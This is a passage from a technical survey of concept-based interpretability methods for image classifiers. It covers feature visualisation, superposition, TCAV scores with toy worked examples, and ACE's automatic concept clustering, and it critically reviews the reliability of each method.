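Olah and colleagues relied partly on feature visualisation to find out what a unit responds to. This technique starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels, using the gradient of the unit's activation, to produce a synthetic picture that activates the unit strongly. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so they regard the picture as evidence of what causes the unit to activate, not only of what correlates with its activation. They also collected the photographs that activated the unit most, to check how it behaves on real images.

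One unit in the middle-to-late layers responds to cars. Its inputs include units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The car unit's filter has positive weights for windows at the top and for wheels at the bottom, so windows above wheels raise the unit's activation.

In a simplified version with two positions, upper and lower, the car unit's weights are 1 for a window in the upper position, 1 for a wheel in the lower position, and 0 for everything else. If the window unit has an activation of 3 in the upper position and the wheel unit has an activation of 4 in the lower position, the car unit receives 3 + 4 = 7. If the car is upside down, the same parts are present, but the car unit receives 0 because the weights for their new positions are 0.

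The weights show that the wheel counts because a wheel unit responded there, and that it has to be below the windows. A heat map might highlight the same wheel, but it would not show either of these things. The weights also make the account testable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports a demanding test of this kind on simpler InceptionV1 units that respond to curved edges. The researchers worked out an algorithm from the weights, then built artificial units by hand to carry it out. These responded to synthetic curves much as the originals did.

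*Zoom In* does not test the car circuit as strongly. The circuit also covers only one step between neighbouring layers, and several more layers lie between the car unit and the "police van" logit. The account also depends on having named the units correctly. Olah notes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the weights make sense only once one understands the units they connect.

### Dog units that also respond to cars

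Some units respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the three don't seem to share a subtle visual property. Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relationships.

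The car circuit suggests how a unit can come to respond to both cars and dogs. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

Suppose one unit responds to poodles and another to beagles, each with an activation of 1, and a car activates both. A later unit can detect cars by adding the two activations and subtracting 1, which gives 1 for a car and 0 for either dog alone. The two units therefore represent three features. A poodle and a beagle at the same position also give 1, the same as a car, but this does little harm if it rarely happens.

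A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. This makes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, easier in large activation spaces. Superposition is a problem for Network Dissection, which gives each unit only its best-matching label, because a unit labeled "dog" may also carry part of the evidence for a car. It also complicates removal experiments, because setting that unit to zero affects the evidence for both.

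### Can feature visualisation be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the synthetic pictures show what a unit does with real photographs. They first built networks in which the pictures are misleading. In one, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation. The classifier switched a unit between two sources, so that the unit responded to feathers in photographs but its visualisation showed a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 reduced its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without any loss of accuracy.

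Few people would deliberately manipulate a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each label, ran it through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what matters in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units as those photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations matched those for cat photographs about as poorly as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The activations became more similar only in the last third.

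They also proved that, for any method of this type, knowing which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations is not enough to predict its response to other images, unless one already knows that the unit computes something very simple.

These results weaken the causal argument in *Zoom In*. The pixels in a visualisation do cause the unit to respond, but possibly through a path in the network that photographs seldom activate. However, the comparison with photographs covered only visualisations of the final labels, not of units in the middle of the network such as the car unit. Olah and colleagues also had evidence from photographs and from the weights. Geirhos and colleagues still advise using visualisations to form hypotheses, though not to confirm them, and always alongside real images.

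### Better names for units

Later work on labelling has mostly tried to loosen Network Dissection's restriction to one concept from a fixed list. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews three such methods. One describes a unit with a logical combination of concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue", which overlaps better with the unit's mask than any single concept. MILAN generates a description in ordinary language from the image regions that activate the unit most. CLIP-Dissect needs no pixel labels. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space, to find which of 20,000 common English words best matches the images that most activate a unit.

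All three can produce a more exact name, but MILAN and CLIP-Dissect again start from the strongest responses, the practice that Fong and Vedaldi had criticised. If the network spreads a concept over many units, even a perfect description of each unit doesn't describe the whole concept. *Net2Vec* avoids that problem by giving each concept its own direction. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still used this approach as a baseline, both with all channels and with only 16.

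## Concept vectors and the TCAV test, 2017 to 2018

*Net2Vec* could find directions only for concepts already labelled in Broden. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) lets users define a concept by collecting photographs of it. It then tests how a label's logit responds to a small step in that concept's direction. TCAV works on a trained classifier without retraining it, and gives one number for each pairing of a concept with a whole class of images, such as "wheel" with "police van". Kim and colleagues released the method in 2017 and published the final version in 2018.

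### From photographs to a concept vector

A user who wants to test "wheel" needs two sets of images, one of wheels and one of random photographs. The wheel images don't have to come from the classifier's training data. The user picks a layer and runs both sets through the network up to that layer, which makes each image a point in activation space. For a convolutional layer, the point's coordinates are the values of every channel at every position, joined into one list. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 gives a list of about 100,000 values.

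A linear classifier then learns to separate the wheel points from the random ones. It computes *v* · *a* + *b*, a weighted sum of the activations *a* plus a constant, and labels a point "wheel" when the result is positive. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weight vector *v* is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the wheel side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept vector for "wheel" in that layer.

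*TCAV*, an early draft of the paper by Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), used between 30 and 500 pictures per concept, because real users may not be able to collect more. With so few points in a space of 100,000 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets, even two sets of random photographs, so its accuracy on the training images is no evidence that the layer represents the concept. Kim and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on held-out images. Classifiers for colours did well throughout GoogLeNet, while those for objects and people improved in later layers. Kim and colleagues also sorted photographs by closeness to a concept vector, for example pictures of doctors by closeness to "lab coat", and checked whether the order made sense.

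Accuracy on held-back images indicates whether the layer represents the concept, while the rest of the method tests whether the classifier uses it (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026, *α-TCAV*).

A vector can also be computed without a linear classifier, by subtracting the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this method for stable vectors and cite a measurement in which it was about 46 times faster than logistic regression, one of the usual linear classifiers.

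For the toy classifier, we can do the subtraction by hand, using the three channel averages as the layer. Adding the wheel to an otherwise empty image changes the averages from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0). Adding the road changes them to (0.5, 0, 1), the same direction as (1, 0, 2). Real photographs of wheels also differ from random ones in other ways, so the vector never isolates the wheel this completely.

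### A small step along the vector

For each image *x* of the class, TCAV computes the directional derivative of the logit along the concept vector:

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

As before, *h* is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, *g* is the part after it, and gₖ gives the logit for label *k*.

In the toy classifier, the gradient of the "police van" logit with respect to the channel averages is the list of weights, (2, 4, 1). The sensitivity along the wheel direction (1, 0, 0) is 2. The road direction (1, 0, 2) has length √5, so the sensitivity along it is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) ÷ √5, or about 1.79.

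The TCAV score is the share of class images for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of class images)

A score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit in 80% of the zebra photographs. The early draft used a cruder version that added the whole concept vector to the activations, ran the remaining layers, and counted the images for which the label's probability rose. The draft calls this somewhat ad hoc, since the vector's length depends on how it is trained. The later score avoids that problem by using the derivative along a vector of length one.

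Counting signs also has a practical motive. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, a later paper with Kim among its authors, point out that the derivatives have no scale known in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a value of 2 is large. But the count throws away a great deal, as the toy classifier shows:

| Concept | Change in the averages | Length of the change | Sensitivity | Contribution to the logit | TCAV score |
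|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lettering | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Road | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2 | 1 |

The last step of this classifier is linear, so the gradient is (2, 4, 1) for every image. The derivative for "wheel" is 2 in every photograph of a police van, so its score is exactly 1. The scores for the lettering and the road are also 1, even though the lettering matters twice as much as the wheel. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, if only a linear step separates the layer from the logit, a concept vector's score is either 0 or 1, regardless of the images. This applies to the averaged layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, another family of convolutional networks.

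When the sensitivity is near zero, a small change in direction can flip the count. The directions (1, 0, −1.99) and (1, 0, −2.01) are almost identical, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0 because their sensitivities are tiny and have opposite signs.

In earlier layers, the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because later units respond to some images and not to others. Suppose an extra unit between the averages and the logit outputs F₁ + F₂ − 2 when this is positive and zero otherwise. A small step towards "wheel" then raises the logit only in photographs where F₁ + F₂ is above 2. If 70 of 100 police van photographs meet that condition, the score is 0.7.

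### The significance test

A linear classifier finds some direction for any set of pictures, so even a meaningless set could get a high score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues keep the concept images fixed and retrain the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random images. A concept that the network represents well should give similar scores every time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when they test several hypotheses.

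The published code runs a slightly different test, which compares the scores with those of random vectors, made by treating one set of random photographs as if it were the concept. Schrouff and colleagues noticed this and confirmed it with the original team. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes this comparison as the usual procedure and notes that the random vectors' average is often very close to 0.5 anyway. Users also tend to run far fewer than 500 repetitions. Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, recommends at least ten random sets.

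The number of runs affects whether an average score is significant. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 is more than three standard errors above 0.5 and passes the test. Over ten runs, the standard error is 0.063, and the same average would not be significant. Passing the test means that the average is unlikely to be due to the choice of random images, but the effect may still be very weak.

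### Relative concept vectors

To test which of several related concepts matters more to a label, Kim and colleagues replace the random images with images of the competing concepts. For example, a linear classifier that separates brown hair from black hair gives a vector that points from one to the other, and the derivative of the label's score along that vector shows which color raises the score. With more than two concepts, they train a classifier to separate each one from all the others combined.

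In the toy classifier, the vector from road to wheel is (1, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0, 1) = (0.5, 0, −1). Its dot product with the weights (2, 4, 1) is 1 − 1 = 0, so neither concept counts for more, which fits their equal contributions of 2. The vector from wheel to lettering is (−1, 1, 0). Scaled to length one, it has a sensitivity of about 1.41, so lettering counts for more than wheel. The relative version can therefore rank concepts that all score 1 on their own. It can't show that any of them matters much, because one of two irrelevant concepts may still rank above the other.

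A vector estimated from photographs would differ slightly from the exact road-to-wheel direction, so the score would be 1 in some runs and 0 in others. If errors in both directions are equally common, the average is close to 0.5 and the significance test correctly finds no difference. A user who ran the method only once would get a 0 or a 1, and either would look conclusive.

### Zebras, dumbbells and aprons

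Kim and colleagues applied relative vectors to every main block of GoogLeNet, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output, and to the last three blocks of Inception v3. For "zebra", they compared "striped" with other patterns such as "dotted" and "zigzagged". "Striped" scored highest wherever the vectors passed the significance test. At mixed4a, in the middle of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also got a high score but failed the test.

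Stripes influenced predictions in the earlier layers. For the class "ping-pong ball", a concept defined by pictures of people of one race had a stronger signal near the output. Kim and colleagues regard scores near the output as evidence of a more direct influence on the prediction. Aslam and colleagues later compared layers across four networks and five datasets, one of them text. Scores from up to four layers before the last were mostly within 0.25, on average, of those at the last layer. That is close enough for a rough ranking, but a difference of 0.25 could make a clear effect look neutral.

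Li gives a worked example for "zebra" at a single layer, mixed4c, with 50 images in each set and ten random sets. "Striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test, and "dotted" failed. Zebras are not zigzagged, so "zigzagged" probably passed because pictures of zigzags share some features with pictures of stripes.

For "dumbbell", the team collected only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. "Arms" was more important than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier synthetic picture that Google engineers had generated to activate a "dumbbell" unit, which included an arm holding the weight. That picture had suggested that the network associated arms with dumbbells, and the score quantified the association.

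The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although the network had received no gender labels. This result depends on whether the vector represents gender or something else common in the pictures of women. Later studies found vectors that mix related concepts and vectors that an attacker can manipulate.

Kim and colleagues also tried the method on images made to fool the network. They altered random noise and a photograph of something other than a zebra until the network classified both as zebras with at least 99% probability. The scores for the pattern concepts were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggest that unusual scores could serve as an alert, but concede that this may not be enough to defend against such images.

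### Photographs with captions

These results are plausible, but that is weak evidence that they are right, since nobody knows what GoogLeNet uses to recognise an apron. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case in which they could find out what a network used. They added a caption to the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to recognise a cab from the vehicle, the word "cab", or both.

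Kim et al. made four versions of the training set, with captions of different reliability, and trained one network on each. In the most reliable version, every caption matched its photograph. In the version with 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit". At 100% noise, the captions were useless.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested each network on photographs without captions to find out what it had learned to use. A network that relied on the picture should still do well, while one that relied on the caption should fail. The paper then built picture vectors from photographs of each class, and caption vectors from images with the caption intact and all the other pixels shuffled.

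For cabs, both accuracy without captions and the score for the picture stayed high in every network. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the caption and sometimes on the picture. Accuracy without captions and the score for the picture both rose as the captions became less reliable.

TCAV passed this test, but the test is small. Kim and colleagues report scores for two of the three classes, and the answer hardly changed for cabs, so most of the evidence comes from cucumbers in four networks. They acknowledge that their ground truth is only approximate, because high accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify from the picture alone, but it may still use the caption when there is one.

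They next asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to answer the same question from heat maps. They used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. Each participant did six tasks on the same network, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, participants saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

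People using the heat maps correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when chance was 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance between picture and caption or chose the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map led people to the correct answer, the other type did not.

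The raters never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand them better than heat maps. Yeh and colleagues write in their review that users were almost always right when given TCAV scores, but the original paper doesn't describe giving users the scores. It compares the scores with people's judgments from heat maps.

*Cause and Effect* (2021) tested TCAV on captioned pictures, and the method did badly. The training set contained no picture of a dog with the caption "cat", so one would expect that caption to count against the label "dog". But in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on these pictures, the derivative of "dog" along the "cat" caption's vector was positive for every image in the sample, which would give the caption a perfect TCAV score for "dog".

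### Retinal scans

Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can damage sight, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on visible signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment, and different signs are typical of different levels. The team tested whether the network was sensitive to the same signs and discussed the results with a medical expert.

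For level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for a sign they do not use. For level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, a category of aneurysms that indicates a more severe grade and is more common at level 2. The network also often graded level 1 images as level 2, which Kim and colleagues considered consistent with the high HMA score. The expert wanted the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

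The score gave the doctor a good hypothesis about the network in terms she already used, but it is weaker evidence about the errors than it seems. A high score for level 1 means that a small step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit. To push an image into level 2, the same step would have to raise the level 2 logit by more, and the level 1 score does not measure that. The team did not report testing the hypothesis by changing the network's response to HMA and checking whether the errors went away.

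### What the score measures

TCAV scores are easy to overinterpret. A score is only the fraction of a class's images for which moving one layer's activations very slightly along a concept vector would raise the logit for that class.

The TCAV score does not measure whether the concept is in the images. In the toy classifier, the sensitivity to "wheel" is 2 both for a van in full view and for a van with its wheels hidden behind a wall. The dogs with "cat" captions suggest that a class could score 1 for a concept that none of its images contain.

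The TCAV score also doesn't measure how much the concept adds to the logit. The road has a lower sensitivity than the wheel, 1.79 against 2, but both contribute 2 to the logit because the road moves the activations further. The score also discards the sizes of the sensitivities. Schrouff and colleagues add that a derivative describes only the effect of a small step along the vector. A larger step might raise a prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

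A controlled experiment showed that a concept the network does not use can pass the TCAV test. A small network learned to tell vertical from horizontal bars, which were red or green at random, and reached 100% accuracy on new images. Colour was no help with the task, but a linear classifier could still detect it in the network's layers. The derivatives along the colour vector were smaller than those for orientation, but the test counts only their signs, and colour came out as significant in two of the three layers.

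Their alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity, applies the idea of integrated gradients to a concept vector. One possible baseline removes a chosen amount of the concept by subtracting a multiple of the concept vector. With that choice the calculation reduces to

gₖ(a) − gₖ(a − λv)

where *a* stands for the image's activations and λ for the amount removed. This is an ordinary intervention: take some of the concept out and see how far the output falls. In the toy classifier, removing exactly what each item added gives 2 for the wheel, 4 for the lettering and 2 for the road, the right contributions. The difficulty is in choosing λ, since in a real photograph nobody knows how much of the activation is due to the wheel.

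The sign count also makes scores hard to reproduce. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the concept vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirmed this on ResNet-50 and several other networks. The variance of the score, however, often stopped shrinking as N grew. They attribute this to images with a derivative close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign. When the supply of random images is fixed, they advise splitting it over several runs and averaging the scores.

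A poor choice of linear classifier makes TCAV scores even less reliable. According to *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), the score should be 0.5 when the network is insensitive to a concept, but vectors from a support vector machine, the usual classifier, can give arbitrary scores.

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with splitting the images. They recommend using all of them to compute a single, more accurate vector and changing the count instead. Each image contributes Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness. An image with a derivative near zero then contributes about 0.5. With α = 0.25, the toy classifier's wheel scores 0.69, the road 0.67 and the lettering 0.84, while the original count gives all three a score of 1. Under their statistical model, a suitable α gives the same average score as splitting the images, with variance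 about a third lower. Averaging over runs still helps with the original count but is unnecessary with the smooth one.

With the setting of α that Schnoor and colleagues consider most principled, each image contributes to the score the probability that its true derivative is positive. This α grows with the number of images used to estimate the vector. With enough images, any nonzero derivative, however small, again counts as 0 or 1, so the improved score still measures confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size.

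## Finding concepts automatically by clustering image segments, 2019

TCAV can only test concepts that a user thinks of. If a user tests "wheel", "siren" and "lettering" on police vans but the classifier relies mainly on the road, none of the three scores will show that reliance. Users also cannot collect photographs for every possible concept. Ghorbani and colleagues, including Kim from the TCAV project, developed Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which cuts up photographs of one class, groups the pieces that produce similar activations, and then computes a TCAV score for each group. Nobody has to collect or label examples of concepts, but someone still has to look at each group and decide what it shows.

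### Three requirements

Having declined to define a concept precisely, Ghorbani and colleagues set out three properties that a concept-based explanation should have:

- **Meaningfulness:** an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings. A single pixel fails this requirement, but a patch of fur may meet it.
- **Coherency:** examples of the concept look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts.
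- **Importance:** the classifier needs the concept to predict the class correctly.

People can check whether a concept is meaningful and coherent by looking at the examples. Its importance depends on the classifier, so ACE estimates it with the TCAV score, which measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to a small step towards the concept in its activations. A high score doesn't show that the classifier needs the concept. Even if wheels score highly for vans, the classifier might still recognise every van with its wheels hidden. The team tested necessity separately, by removing concepts from images.

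### From 50 photographs to a ranked list

The team applied ACE to Inception-V3 for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, the procedure is:

1. Take 50 training images and divide each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The algorithm, SLIC, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
2. Cut out each segment, enlarge it to the network's input size without preserving its proportions, and fill the space around it with grey.
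3. Run each enlarged segment through the network and record its activations at a late layer called mixed_8.
4. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, and keep the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre.
5. Discard clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
6. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept images.

The three resolutions are meant to capture textures, parts and whole objects. Together they produce about 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 per class. Step 4 keeps at most 1,000 segments per class.

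Step 5 keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. (The segments must be counted before trimming, since a trimmed cluster has at most 40.) Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so its cluster should be kept. Grass from a single picture may also form a tight cluster, because its segments are so similar, but the rule removes it.

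Ghorbani and colleagues chose the layer and the clustering method after trying several. Earlier layers were better at grouping colours and textures, and later ones at grouping objects, so mixed_8 was a compromise. Another reasonable choice of either could produce a different list of concepts.

### Police vans, basketball jerseys and carousel lights

For "police van", the most important concepts included the tyre and the police lettering. The asphalt was not important, although it appeared in nearly every photograph. A method that only found features common to police van photographs would have listed the asphalt too. These results suggest that Inception-V3 responds more consistently to the tyre and the lettering than to the asphalt when it scores a police van.

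The most important concept for "basketball" was less expected, because it was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The team checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them, so jerseys were a useful cue for a network trained only to get the label right. A TCAV user would probably have tested "ball" and might never have thought of "jersey". ACE was designed to find concepts like this. For "carousel", ACE found lights, poles and seats as separate concepts, and the lights mattered more than the seats.

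These findings apply to one network at one layer. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, built an interactive tool for browsing ACE's output and used it on GoogLeNet, with an earlier layer and 10 clusters per class instead of 25. They extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 classes. Across seven kinds of vehicle, including police vans, jeeps and ambulances, windows and sides were the most influential concepts. Wheels were also influential, but less so. Urban backgrounds were influential for several of the classes but not for "jeep", whose photographs showed deserts and woodland.

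In a trial of the tool with ten people who were not experts in deep learning, one participant asked why the "police" letters had a negative influence on "police van". The tool could not explain this. Lettering was among the most important concepts for Inception-V3, so the two results conflict. The networks, layers and cluster settings all differed, and nobody has varied them one at a time to find out which caused the difference. "The wheel matters for police vans" is therefore a claim about a particular network and setup, and it needs to be checked again when either changes.

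### Do people see one thing in each cluster?

To test coherency, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked them to find the one that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts, and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand in Broden, the dataset used in Network Dissection. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the Broden questions correctly.

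A second experiment, also with 30 people, tested whether the concepts were meaningful. Participants saw four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People agree well on roughly what a cluster shows but much less on how broad the concept is, which matters for claims such as that the classifier uses faces.

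Later tests gave much lower figures. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) tested ACE on a ResNet-18 with pictures of birds, cars, and members of the cat and dog families. Online workers accepted 53% of ACE's patches as interpretable. They judged two patches from the same ACE concept to be similar only 31% of the time.

Part of the gap comes from the questions people were asked. Davoodi and colleagues told workers that a good patch contains identifying parts of the subject and nothing else, so even a coherent cluster of asphalt patches would fail. Their similarity test was also hard, and the best of the seven methods reached 43%. But finding an odd one out can be very easy if the intruder is different enough. Fel and colleagues ran a similar task on concepts from their own method, CRAFT, and took the intruder from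 a different concept in the same class. Machine learning experts found it 70% of the time and other people 61%, while guessing among the five images would give 20%.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, also tested whether people could distinguish between concepts of one class. Participants saw a highlighted region in a photograph and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. With k-means clusters, they were right 66% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 45% for Inception-V3, both trained on ImageNet, and 79% for a ResNet-50 trained on birds. The clusters only approximated ACE, because they came from activations at single positions in whole photographs, without any cutting or grey filling. Even so, the 45% for Inception-V3, the network ACE was first tested on, is far below the 99% reported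 for ACE.

None of these experiments tests whether the concepts help people understand the classifier. Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people some of a classifier's decisions with explanations and then asking them to predict its decisions on new images. They divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

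| Task | ACE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Two species of fox | 0.78 | 0.90 |

ACE helped on the first two tasks, but less than an ordinary heat map. On the foxes, no method in the study did better than no explanation.

### Removing and adding the top five concepts

To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes. They segmented each image as before, assigned every segment to its nearest concept, and removed concepts from the image in order of their TCAV scores. Removing the top five caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. In the reverse test, adding only the top five restored about 80% of the original accuracy. For comparison, they also removed and added concepts in random order and from least to most important.

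Removing a concept's segments is better evidence than the scores alone because it intervenes on the image, but the test doesn't control for area. A concept whose segments show most of a van covers far more pixels than one whose segments show lettering, so removing it would hurt the prediction more simply because of its size. The test also gives the network unfamiliar images, as occlusion with a grey square does.

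*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) compared ACE with three later methods on a ResNet-34, changing the concepts in the activations rather than the pixels. Adding concepts in order of importance gave an average accuracy on ImageNet of 0.691 for ACE and between 0.908 and 0.969 for the others. Removing concepts gave an average loss of accuracy (higher is better) of 0.510 for ACE and 0.484, 0.752 and 0.891 for the others. At least by these measures, ACE's ranking does pick out concepts that matter, but later methods usually do it better.

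### Parts without their arrangement

One experiment in the ACE paper tests whether a class's most important concepts are enough for a classifier to recognize the class. For each class, the team made 100 images by pasting examples of the four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. Inception-V3 labeled more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 classes, including "zebra" and "liner", and more than 40% correctly for over half of the classes. These results are far above chance, which is 0.1% (0.001 as a fraction) for 1,000 classes, not the 0.001% given in the paper.

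For those classes, the parts can be sufficient even when they aren't arranged as an animal or a ship. The car unit described in *Zoom In* has weights that favour windows positioned above wheels, which suggests that GoogLeNet responds to arrangement to some degree, but a classifier may do so and still have enough evidence without it. The pasted pieces also keep their internal structure. At the coarsest resolution, a segment covers a fifteenth of the photograph on average, which is enough for a whole wheel with its hubcap in the right place.

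The finding fits other evidence from the same year. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a variant of ResNet-50 that scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores, so it has no information about how the patches fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images. The paper points out that such a classifier would give five unconnected wheels a higher score for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

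Some ordinary networks behave similarly, though they are not built that way. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept local detail but destroyed the overall shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image.

Newer models vary widely in how sensitive they are to the arrangement of an image's parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model scores a point only if it labels both pictures correctly, so it cannot score highly by using the patches alone. Among 86 models, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP,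 a transformer of the same size trained on images paired with text, scored 77.8%, although the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet. SigLIP might not recognize a stitched zebra that Inception-V3 recognizes, but the stitching test would have to be repeated on SigLIP to find out.

### Enlarged pieces on a grey background

To measure which image segments a network treats as similar, ACE resizes each segment to the network's input size, which produces a kind of image that was not in the training data. A wheel hub that took up a small part of a photograph fills the whole frame, and a long strip of lettering may be stretched out of shape. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportion.

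The grey filling around a segment can also affect the network's response. Inception-V3 receives the grey value, 117.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, as zero, so a uniform grey area is close to neutral at the input, but filters that detect edges respond to the border between the grey and the segment. Two segments could therefore end up in one cluster partly because SLIC cut them to similar outlines. Fel and colleagues also warn that the filling may bias the explanations.

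Even neutral filling would affect the clusters, because the distance between segments depends on how much of the frame each one fills as well as on what it shows. In the toy classifier, a wheel segment that fills all four regions has channel averages of (4, 0, 0). If it fills only two regions and the others are filled with grey that has zero activation, the averages are (2, 0, 0). Empty sky gives (0, 0, 0). The half-filled wheel is as far from the full wheel as it is from the sky, so k-means could group it with either.

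Another drawback of clustering is that each segment can belong to only one cluster. In the toy classifier, a segment that is half wheel and half lettering has averages of (2, 2, 0), equally far from the wheel and lettering clusters, and ACE has to assign it to one of them. The method can also split what people regard as a single concept. It returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores, and the team could not tell whether the network represents them differently or the clustering had divided them needlessly. Some clusters made no sense to people, although none of these was among the top five for its class.

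People also name the clusters. Researchers saw basketball jerseys in one cluster, but the network may be responding to the large numerals, shiny fabric or human torsos in the same segments. Clustering cannot separate properties that always occur together, and neither can the TCAV score, since the concept vector comes from the same segments. ACE also misses properties that don't occupy a region of their own, such as symmetry or the number of wheels.

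ACE also cannot reconstruct a prediction from its clusters. Zhang and colleagues point out that it discards unused segments and each remaining segment's distance from its cluster's centre, and records a concept only as present or absent. The activations cannot be rebuilt from this record, so nobody can run the rest of the network on them to measure how much of the "police van" logit the clusters account for.

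## Splitting activations into concept parts, 2020 to 2025

ACE has to assign a segment that is half wheel and half lettering to a single cluster, but a sum of concept vectors can represent both. In the toy classifier, the segment's averages of (2, 2, 0) equal 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0), where the multipliers give the amount of each concept. Zhang and colleagues used such sums in Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE). Because a sum approximates the original activations, one can feed it back into the network and see what the classifier predicts.

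### Non-negative matrix factorisation

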